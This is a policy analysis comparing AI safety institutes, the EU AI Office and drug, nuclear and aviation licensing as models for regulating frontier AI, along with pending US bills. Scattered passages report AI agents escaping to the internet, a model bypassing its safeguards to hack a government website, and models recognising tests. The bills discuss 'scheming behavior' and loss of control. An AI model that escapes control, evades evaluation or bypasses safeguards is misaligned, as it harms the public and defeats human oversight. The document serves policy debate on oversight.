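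Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute depend less on early access to models. It could write the requirements for private firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that met them. It could also research verification, the techniques for checking that a developer or a government is keeping an agreement about AI. This work would keep the institute useful if the White House cut off its access again, but the institute would still lose advance warning about particular models.

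### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute began in the same month as the British one. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it without an act of Congress, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

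President Trump's officials could therefore change it just as easily. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on cyber and biological risks, but it also had to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The staff who judge the models thus gained a part in promoting them abroad, a milder version of the conflict that ruined the Atomic Energy Commission.

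By October 2026 CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The US centre is struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it tiny and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In April, a new director lost the job within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

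Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's managers to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, since a unit can gain influence by telling its political superiors what they want to hear.

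The centre still produces useful work. On 16 October it published ten voluntary practices for AI training and testing with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

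An agent's escape to the internet, as at OpenAI in May, would count as a control incident even if it did no damage. The ten practices include telling the government about incidents and restarting a test only once the company's leaders are satisfied with the safeguards, but a developer can ignore all of them without penalty. California's binding law set too high a threshold. Washington has now chosen a sensible one but has not put it into law.

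#### The executive order of June 2026

The president's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models could have given the centre a leading role. Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator. The White House planned a signing ceremony for the executive order on 21 May but called it off after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The version Trump signed in June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

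The order gave most of the work to security agencies and the Treasury. Within 60 days the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and CISA had to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and they had to consult NIST and White House officials. The NSA then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". CAISI, which has the government's specialists in testing AI models, has a formal role only through its parent agency, NIST. In practice CAISI has stayed involved. Anthropic reported that CAISI examined the safeguards on Fable 5.

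The NSA is well placed to judge hacking skills, but The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* states that the designation depends on cyber capabilities, so a model mediocre at hacking but excellent at biology could avoid it. The threshold is also classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has applied it consistently or treated a well-connected company more leniently.

#### What the lack of a statute cost

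Britain's experience shows that a body can do good work without a statute. Its institute had money, respected staff and ministers who wanted it to succeed, and it probably started testing sooner than it would have if Parliament had spent a year debating its powers. A body without a statute can also change its tests more easily, which helps in a new field, because nobody in 2023 could have written a good list of the tests a 2026 model would need.

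The American centre had the same weak legal position but lacked the political support. Within about 18 months, officials changed its name twice, altered its purpose and removed a director, and its public reports stopped, all without a vote in Congress. When members of Congress asked about the missing reports, they could not point to a specific duty to publish them. A British government that lost interest in its own institute could do much the same.

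A statute would not have prevented all of this, because presidents can now dismiss agency heads at will, as Thomas points out, and Congress can cut a statutory body's funding as easily as any other's. But a law could have fixed the centre's purpose and required it to publish its results within a set time. An administration that wanted to silence the centre would then have had to break the law openly or persuade Congress to change it.

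### The EU AI Office

The European Union has passed its AI Act and is now trying to find people to enforce it. In August, its AI Office gained the power to inspect general-purpose models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

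National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but they have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named a national point of contact to the Commission. These delays matter less for frontier developers because the Office deals with general-purpose models itself.

The Office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. The first concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the companies that received these requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.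 The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

Each information request from the EU AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are not good enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. This procedure puts the risk of a bad answer on the company from the start, whereas California's attorney general is still in dispute with OpenAI over its answers to his subpoenas. The British institute has no comparable procedure.

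Staffing is the Office's worst problem. Only about 35 of its roughly 145 employees work on the most powerful models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report that puts the likely need at more than 150. The EU's rigid pay scales slow recruitment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its lead scientific adviser. Part-time advisers can help interpret results, but the Office still needs staff to run the tests and read the documents.

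The Office has too few people to do everything, so it has to set priorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, wants it to concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. She told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting all its effort to hacking and loss of control because they make headlines. Both concerns are fair, but the 35 specialists are the Office's scarcest staff, so it makes sense to keep them on the few models that could cause a catastrophe and let some of the other 110 people pursue missing copyright summaries.

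The Office also lacks information, and its power to request it helps only once officials know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a way for the public to submit complaints. A whistleblower inside OpenAI could have warned regulators in June, when staff saw the alarm.

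The Office is only partly independent. Commissioners do not take orders from national governments, and companies can challenge their decisions in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change a fine. That is stronger accountability than either technical institute has. But the Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and tries to build up European technology companies. When the Commission announced a €890 million fine for Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. An official who thinks OpenAI deserves a penalty has to persuade colleagues who are worried about tariffs. A separate agency would also face that pressure, though less directly.

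### Two proposals to build on CAISI

The two main American proposals for a stronger technical institute would build on the existing one. OpenAI published its plan on the same day as the president's order, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published hers in October.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member, and its staff would have access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

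CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The duty to publish gives CAISI's warnings more force. A company that released a model after CAISI had warned of a serious danger would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and, if something went wrong, a court. OpenAI says that developers should not receive blanket protection from liability. A careful company would think hard before ignoring such a warning, but one short of money or convinced that rivals were about to overtake it might not. Publication also does little good if the harm comes quickly.

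The order of the steps is a bigger worry. Evaluation would become compulsory only when CAISI was ready, which could take years for a body with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws at the start, companies would be free of California's rules long before anyone had to evaluate their models. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had completed its first compulsory evaluations.

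Under the plan, companies would have to report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, but not those involving research prototypes like the one mainly responsible for the July attack. OpenAI also proposes regular outside assessments of powerful models used inside companies, including how staff monitor them. An assessment could have exposed the weak controls, but only if it had taken place in the six weeks between the first escape to the internet and the break-in.

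Cantwell's framework addresses that gap directly. MeriTalk reports that NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and that her list of risks includes agents that escape from secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. Developers would have to give them the access they need, report any loss of control over an agent, and pass independent audits against the federal safeguards before releasing a model. Release therefore seems to depend on the audit, which is much closer to a veto than anything OpenAI suggests. But the framework is an outline, and a bill would have to settle who stops a developer that fails the audit from releasing its model.

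MeriTalk's account names NIST, not CAISI, though CAISI's staff would probably do much of the work. The wording could matter because Congress created NIST by statute, so no cabinet secretary can rename it or rewrite its purpose with an announcement. But NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, and its scientists may not want to become inspectors.

Cantwell may soon be able to push her plan. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues, and she could return to the chair of the committee. She would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes because several Republican senators want action. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, which he considers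 very hard at today's level of concern.

OpenAI and Cantwell both want a stronger federal capacity to test models and more disclosure by developers, and these shared parts of their plans have the best chance. Congress could establish CAISI in statute, increase its budget and require it to publish, without yet deciding whether anyone should have a veto. This would repair most of the damage of the past 18 months and give a later Congress a working institution to which it could add powers.

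### What a country without a frontier developer can gain

Canada has an institute of this type even though it has no frontier developer. The country cannot shape how the leading models are built, but its companies and public services will use them. Foreign developers can also cause harm in a country where they have no laboratory. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

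An institute first gives such a country specialists who can tell its ministers what is happening in AI. When a developer claims that a new filter stops 99% of attacks, a government without specialists cannot check the claim. Canadian staff could also run tests that foreign evaluators have little reason to run, such as whether safeguards work as well in French as in English, or how a model behaves when connected to a Canadian hospital's software. Japan has an even stronger reason to test in its own language.

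Canada can do much of this without anyone's permission, because it can download open-weight models and test them as thoroughly as it likes. If the British estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap between open and closed models is right, tests on the best open models would give Canadian officials a fair idea of what closed models could do about half a year earlier. That is too late to influence the first release, but early enough to prepare for when criminals can run models with the same capability at home. The estimate covers only hacking, and the gap may be different for biology.

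Start-up costs are lower than they were in 2023. Britain offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free of charge, and several other national institutes already use it. In April, Kendall named Canada as one of the "middle powers" Britain wanted to work with, and Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A Canadian team of a few dozen could start with tested tools and spend its time on local problems.

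Canada should not, however, build its plans around early access to closed models. Britain had the best-known institute in the world and long-standing agreements with the developers, yet a request from the White House was enough to put its access in doubt.

Canada also could not easily copy the EU's solution of making obligations a condition of market access. Canada has about a tenth of the EU's population, so a developer that disliked its rules would lose little by delaying a launch there. A less burdensome law would require companies to give Canada the same safety documents they already have to give the AI Office. Sending a second copy would add little work for developers, though they might object to sharing trade secrets more widely.

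Some analysts criticise these institutes for duplicating the work of existing bodies, according to IAPS, and the risk of duplication grows with each new institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. If all of them run the same hacking tests on the same American model, the later ones add very little. Japan's institute has concentrated on developing standardised procedures, which other countries can use even without access to a model. Canada could specialise in the same way, for example in testing the agents that banks and power companies are starting to use. It could then exchange its results for what Britain learns from models before release. The developers would have to agree, because they set the terms of Britain's access to their unreleased models.

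## Licensing regulators for medicines, nuclear power and aviation

Britain's institute lost access to new models for 17 days because no law required developers to provide it. A licensing regulator is in a much stronger position, because a company must submit evidence and get its approval before selling a drug, running a reactor or delivering an airliner.

People who want to license frontier models usually point to one of three American agencies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

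| Agency | Staff | Annual budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 18,057 | $7.0 billion | Companies 52%, taxpayers 48% |
| FDA's human drugs programme | 6,929 | $2.5 billion | Companies 73%, taxpayers 27% |
| NRC | about 2,800 | just under $1 billion | Almost entirely licence holders and applicants |
| FAA | about 45,000 | over $20 billion | Mostly taxes on air tickets and fuel |
| FAA's aviation safety office | about 7,500 | about $1.8 billion | As for the FAA |

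The FDA figures are for the 2026 financial year and come from its latest budget request; those for the NRC and FAA are approximate. Most FAA staff run air traffic control. The FDA had 20,306 posts a year earlier, before a restructuring in which it laid off nearly 1,900 people and another 1,200 took early retirement, according to the radio station WHBL. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that no scientific reviewer or inspector was laid off, but the drugs programme has 14% fewer posts than before. Even so, it has almost 200 times as many people as the EU AI Office has working on the most powerful models.

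### How the FDA approves a drug

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the FDA its animal test results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial can start if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days and a local ethics board agrees. The agency can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. Holds are rare, and staff more often send comments on how to improve the trial.

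The trials then get larger in stages. The figures below come from FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and signs that it works | About 33% |
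| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether it works and catch rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the three rates leaves about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1. So most drugs fail before the FDA has to decide whether to allow their sale, while only a limited number of people are exposed to them.

The company then submits all its animal and human data in an application to sell the drug. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete and can refuse to consider it if a study is missing. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists review the applications it accepts. The FDA aims to act on at least 90% of applications within ten months for standard drugs and six months for priority drugs.

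The company must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. "Safe" means that the clinical benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) explains.

For decades the FDA normally wanted two good trials as proof. In February 2026 it changed the default to one trial plus supporting evidence, such as data on a related disease. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced the change in a medical journal and pointed out that the law had allowed it since 1997. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The change shows that an agency's leaders can make a licensing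 system much stricter or looser without touching the statute, so a law requiring "approval" for AI models would only partly determine how strict the licensing is.

The FDA can approve a drug on the condition that further studies are done or distribution is restricted, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018) describes. For some drugs, patients must have laboratory tests or join a registry that records side effects, according to the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*.

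Withdrawing a drug is much harder for a regulator than refusing to approve it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the agency did not withdraw approval until April 2023, when patients had been taking the drug for 12 years.

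### Why companies produce the evidence

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity of its solvent. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI models, starts with this case because it led to the 1938 law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

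A serious weakness of the 1938 law was that a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days. When the maker of thalidomide, a sedative, applied in 1960, the FDA's reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. This delayed the drug until doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a drug could be sold, and to make companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The American AI Security Act would apply the 1938 arrangement to AI by letting a developer release a model if the government's review ran late.

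The power to keep a product off the market changes what companies spend money on. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks AI could benefit in the same way. A rich company can budget for a fine imposed after a sale, but it can't sell a new drug without FDA approval.

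The same power also makes it easier for the regulator to get information. An FDA reviewer who lacks a document doesn't need a subpoena and can wait, because the company loses money every day until it sends the document. But AI Now also found that the FDA's ability to act, and its record of success, fall sharply once a drug is on sale. A licensing law therefore has to require most of the evidence before a product is approved.

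### What deadlines and fees did to the FDA

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency promised to meet target dates. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Sick people got useful drugs more than a year earlier, a large benefit that critics of the fees sometimes overlook.

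Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues then examined whether the deadlines led to safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they compared drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved earlier or after missing the deadline. They counted how many later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label.

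The first version put the rate at 14% for drugs approved just before the deadline and 3% for the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, said the FDA's own records also omitted many, and published new figures for 1993 to 2005. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the new rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

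That is a threefold difference, but it comes from about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a handful would change it noticeably. Relias Media's *News Briefs* lists some notorious drugs among those near the deadline, including the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which damaged livers.

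The main dispute is about cause. Reviewers may have hurried and missed something, or the difficult drugs may have taken longest to review, so that they clustered at the deadline and would have caused trouble anyway. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, criticised a later version of Carpenter's analysis for errors in its data and for leaving out obvious confounding variables, which could produce the pattern without any rushing. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his employer, but the objection is a good one.

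*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern where no law sets the date. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved at those times have more reports of hospitalisation and death. This pattern is harder to attribute to difficult drugs alone, because there is no obvious reason for them all to be ready at those times, although reviewers could still be clearing difficult applications then. On balance, hurrying probably does some harm, and abolishing official deadlines probably would not stop reviewers from hurrying.

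Industry fees had grown to cover nearly half of the FDA's spending by the 2025 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The same report shows fees rising by almost a third from 2021 to 2026, while money from Congress rose by about 4%. Congress has to renew the main drug fees every five years, and the current authorisation runs out at the end of September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies it regulates. AI Now objects that the FDA also has to account to these companies for its budget, which gives them leverage over the agency.

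Restricting how fees can be spent can also distort an agency's work. For the first ten years that the FDA collected fees, the law barred it from spending them on monitoring drugs after approval, so reviews had a growing source of income and safety monitoring did not. A levy on AI developers should fund all of the regulator's work, including inspections after release, and the companies should have no say in the regulator's targets.

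Ministers can also influence how quickly a regulator reviews a product. Under a pilot voucher programme, the FDA promises a decision within months to companies that, for example, make their drugs more affordable or manufacture them in the United States. Eighteen products received vouchers in 2025. Lower prices are welcome, but they have no bearing on whether a drug is safe enough to review quickly. An AI regulator could come under similar pressure to speed up a review for a developer that builds data centres in a politically favoured state.

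### Nuclear inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC recovers almost its whole budget from the industry. It charges a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on a particular application or inspection, and operators also pay an annual fee of over $5 million for each operating reactor. Congress still decides how much the agency may spend, and the NRC, unlike the FDA, does not have to renegotiate its fees with companies every five years. The nuclear industry therefore has less leverage over the NRC than drug companies have over the FDA.

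A drawback of hourly charges is that an applicant with an unfamiliar design pays for the time the regulator needs to understand it. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate, which was less than half the normal one. An AI regulator that charged by the hour would similarly make new companies pay for the time it spent learning about their technology.

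The NRC's best-known practice is to station its own inspectors at power plants. It started in the late 1970s and normally has two resident inspectors at each site. They work there full time, watch the control room and maintenance, read the plant's records, and get help from visiting specialists. The owner must give them an office and the same access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

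An inspector who has lunch with the same engineers for years will probably start to trust them, and may not want to cause them trouble. The NRC therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site, although this regularly removes the person who knows the plant best. Seven years is a reasonable compromise for a reactor that runs for decades. Proposals to embed evaluators in AI companies raise the same problem, but AI systems change every few months, so replacing an evaluator after two or three years would sacrifice less useful knowledge.

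Inspectors on site can also miss serious problems. At Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where acid ate almost through the reactor's lid, resident inspectors knew that rust and boric acid were clogging filters inside the reactor building, but did not realise what that meant. An inspector based at OpenAI might have heard about the alarm of 27 June on the same day, but would also have needed the technical knowledge to see that it was serious and the authority to stop the evaluation.

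Licensing has not protected the NRC from political pressure. An executive order of May 2025 required it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the president dismissed one of its commissioners the following month. If the evidence from the FDA is right, there is reason to worry about how the NRC will handle difficult applications as that deadline approaches.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

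Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to certify the design. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on the requirements the aircraft must meet, known as the certification basis. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The manufacturer does the calculations and tests, someone checks the results for the FAA, and the agency issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

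A large airliner has far too many parts for the FAA's engineers to check them all. The law therefore lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA but stay on the company's payroll. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees during the 737 MAX's certification, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The FDA, by contrast, uses its own examiners and has companies pay for them.

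The MAX was a new version of a 1960s airliner, with bigger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make the software repeatedly force the aircraft towards the ground.

Boeing first designed the MCAS software to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Key FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual because it believed the software worked only in rare high-speed conditions. The FAA eventually delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

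A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a bad sensor reading had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down.

Investigators for a House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

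Delegation was one of several causes of the 737 MAX crashes. The design was bad, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. The FAA also made a poor decision on its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, yet the agency let the MAX keep flying until several days after the second crash. But delegation meant that the people who understood the danger worked for Boeing, which wanted the certificate, and the FAA had too few staff of its own to ask the right questions.

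Congress kept delegation, but a 2020 law gave the FAA more control over who may act for it and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with those people. In 2019, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of certifying each new MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing do this again in alternate weeks.

*Certified Safe* recommends the FAA as the main pattern for AI and calls its process remarkably successful, because American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the paper came out in 2024. That record is very good, but it excludes the 346 people who died abroad in an aircraft model the FAA had certified.

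An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate, because so much of the expertise is in the companies. If it has to use a developer's employees, it should choose and pay them itself, and repeat a sample of their tests without telling them which ones.

### Would licensing work for AI models?

A drug company tests whether its product treats a particular disease. A frontier model has no single purpose, and there is no agreed measure of when it is safe. AI Now concludes that FDA-style approval suits specific applications much better than the general models underneath them. For example, someone can check whether a system reads X-rays correctly. AI Now suspects that nobody could list the possible harms of a general model in advance, and suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system.

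AI models also differ from medicines in who bears the risk. The FDA approves a dangerous cancer drug because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit, and can refuse the drug. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have used the model. An AI regulator therefore can't simply adopt the FDA's standard for acceptable risk.

*Certified Safe* addresses the problem of measurement by copying the FAA's certification basis. For each model, the regulator would list specific requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. According to the paper, two of the biggest obstacles are writing a complete list and finding reliable experiments. For example, a certificate based on tests of one agent at a time could have missed what OpenAI's agents were able to do together in the July attack. Unlike medicines, models also sometimes recognise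 that they are being tested.

An FDA-style review, at ten months, would also be too slow. Anthropic went from the first Mythos to Mythos 5.1 between April and September 2026, but a review of the first Mythos that started in April would have finished in February 2027. By then, if the British estimate of the open-weight gap holds, anyone could probably have downloaded a model about as good at hacking.

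The best reply is that most of the review can happen before the model is finished. *Certified Safe* proposes that a developer should need permission before starting a large training run, and should have to describe the model, its security measures and the abilities it expects the model to gain. The regulator would monitor the run and settle the list of requirements while it was under way. Only the final experiments would have to wait until the model was finished, and these might take weeks. This approach depends on staff who can follow several training runs at once, which neither the American centre nor the EU AI Office currently has.

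Developers also keep changing models after release by adjusting safeguards, connecting new tools and allowing more computation per task. Requiring a new licence for every change would delay fixes to faults, but if no change required one, the licence would soon describe a system that no longer existed. The 737 MAX had the second problem, because Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the early safety analysis. American medical device law offers a sensible compromise. Since 2022 it has let manufacturers get advance approval for a list of planned changes and the tests they will run on each. An AI developer could use such a list for routine updates and apply again for larger changes, such as giving agents ten times as much computation.

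An AI regulator would also have few applicants. *Certified Safe* counts this as an advantage, because a regulator with a few very large models to check can study each one properly. But with few decisions to examine, flaws in the regulator's own work would be harder to detect. Carpenter could look for the effect of deadlines because the FDA had approved 314 drugs in 13 years, whereas a regulator that licensed ten models a year might take decades to discover a similar flaw. It would also depend on a few powerful companies, and refusing one of them a license would be a national event. The FAA depends in the same way on Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners.

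Opponents add that licensing protects established companies. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a recipe for technological stagnation. AI Now favours tougher regulation but agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. Requiring licences only above a high computing threshold would spare small developers, but a newcomer would face the full burden when it became a serious rival to the established companies.

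The early stages of the drug process seem to transfer best. A company must notify the FDA before the first volunteer takes a drug, and the trial starts small. The equivalent for AI would be permission for a developer to use a powerful model internally, first with a few isolated agents and then with more agents and wider access. A law that copied only the last step, approval for sale, would not have covered the July attack. A final verdict that a general-purpose model is safe is the weakest part of the analogy, and basing a law on it would be unwise until the tests are better.

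### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain scale and revoke their licences if necessary. OpenAI's current plan, however, does not include a veto. The clearest American proposal in the spirit of Altman's 2023 proposal is now the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025.

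The bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to take part before putting the model on the market. On request, the developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights and design details. The department would run standard tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, attacks on critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior". A developer that released a model without complying would pay a heavy fine for each day of the violation.

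This access is much stronger than anything the British or American institutes have. With the weights, government staff could run a model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they liked. They would also have to protect the weights, because a spy who stole them could run the model too. The Energy Department is a reasonable choice for this work, since its laboratories have kept nuclear weapons secrets for decades and employ weapons experts.

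The department has conflicts of interest, though. It promotes the use of AI in science and has offered its own land for AI data centres, so it would be judging companies that it also wants as partners and tenants. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict.

The bill's other weak point is that it appears to make release depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. If so, a developer could cooperate fully, get a terrible result and still release the model, which would leave the bill some way short of creating an FDA for AI. Starting this way is defensible, because nobody yet knows where to set a pass mark and the test results would help to find out. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include a pass mark. In the meantime, the bill should at least let the department delay a release for a short, fixed period after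 an alarming result.

The computing threshold would be hard to update. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This stops an official from extending the programme to small companies alone, but a model that reached the same abilities with less computation would not be covered until Congress acted. Since the duties apply before a model goes on the market, a developer could apparently use a dangerous model internally for months without it being tested.

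Other bills let a developer release a model unless the government acts, so a slow or timid government could fail to stop a release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that under the FRONTIER Act a new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess models, but the models themselves would need no licence. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, with a role for the courts if the government wants to block a release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Hawley-Blumenthal, by contrast, would require a developer that refuses the tests to keep its model off the market, even if no official acted.

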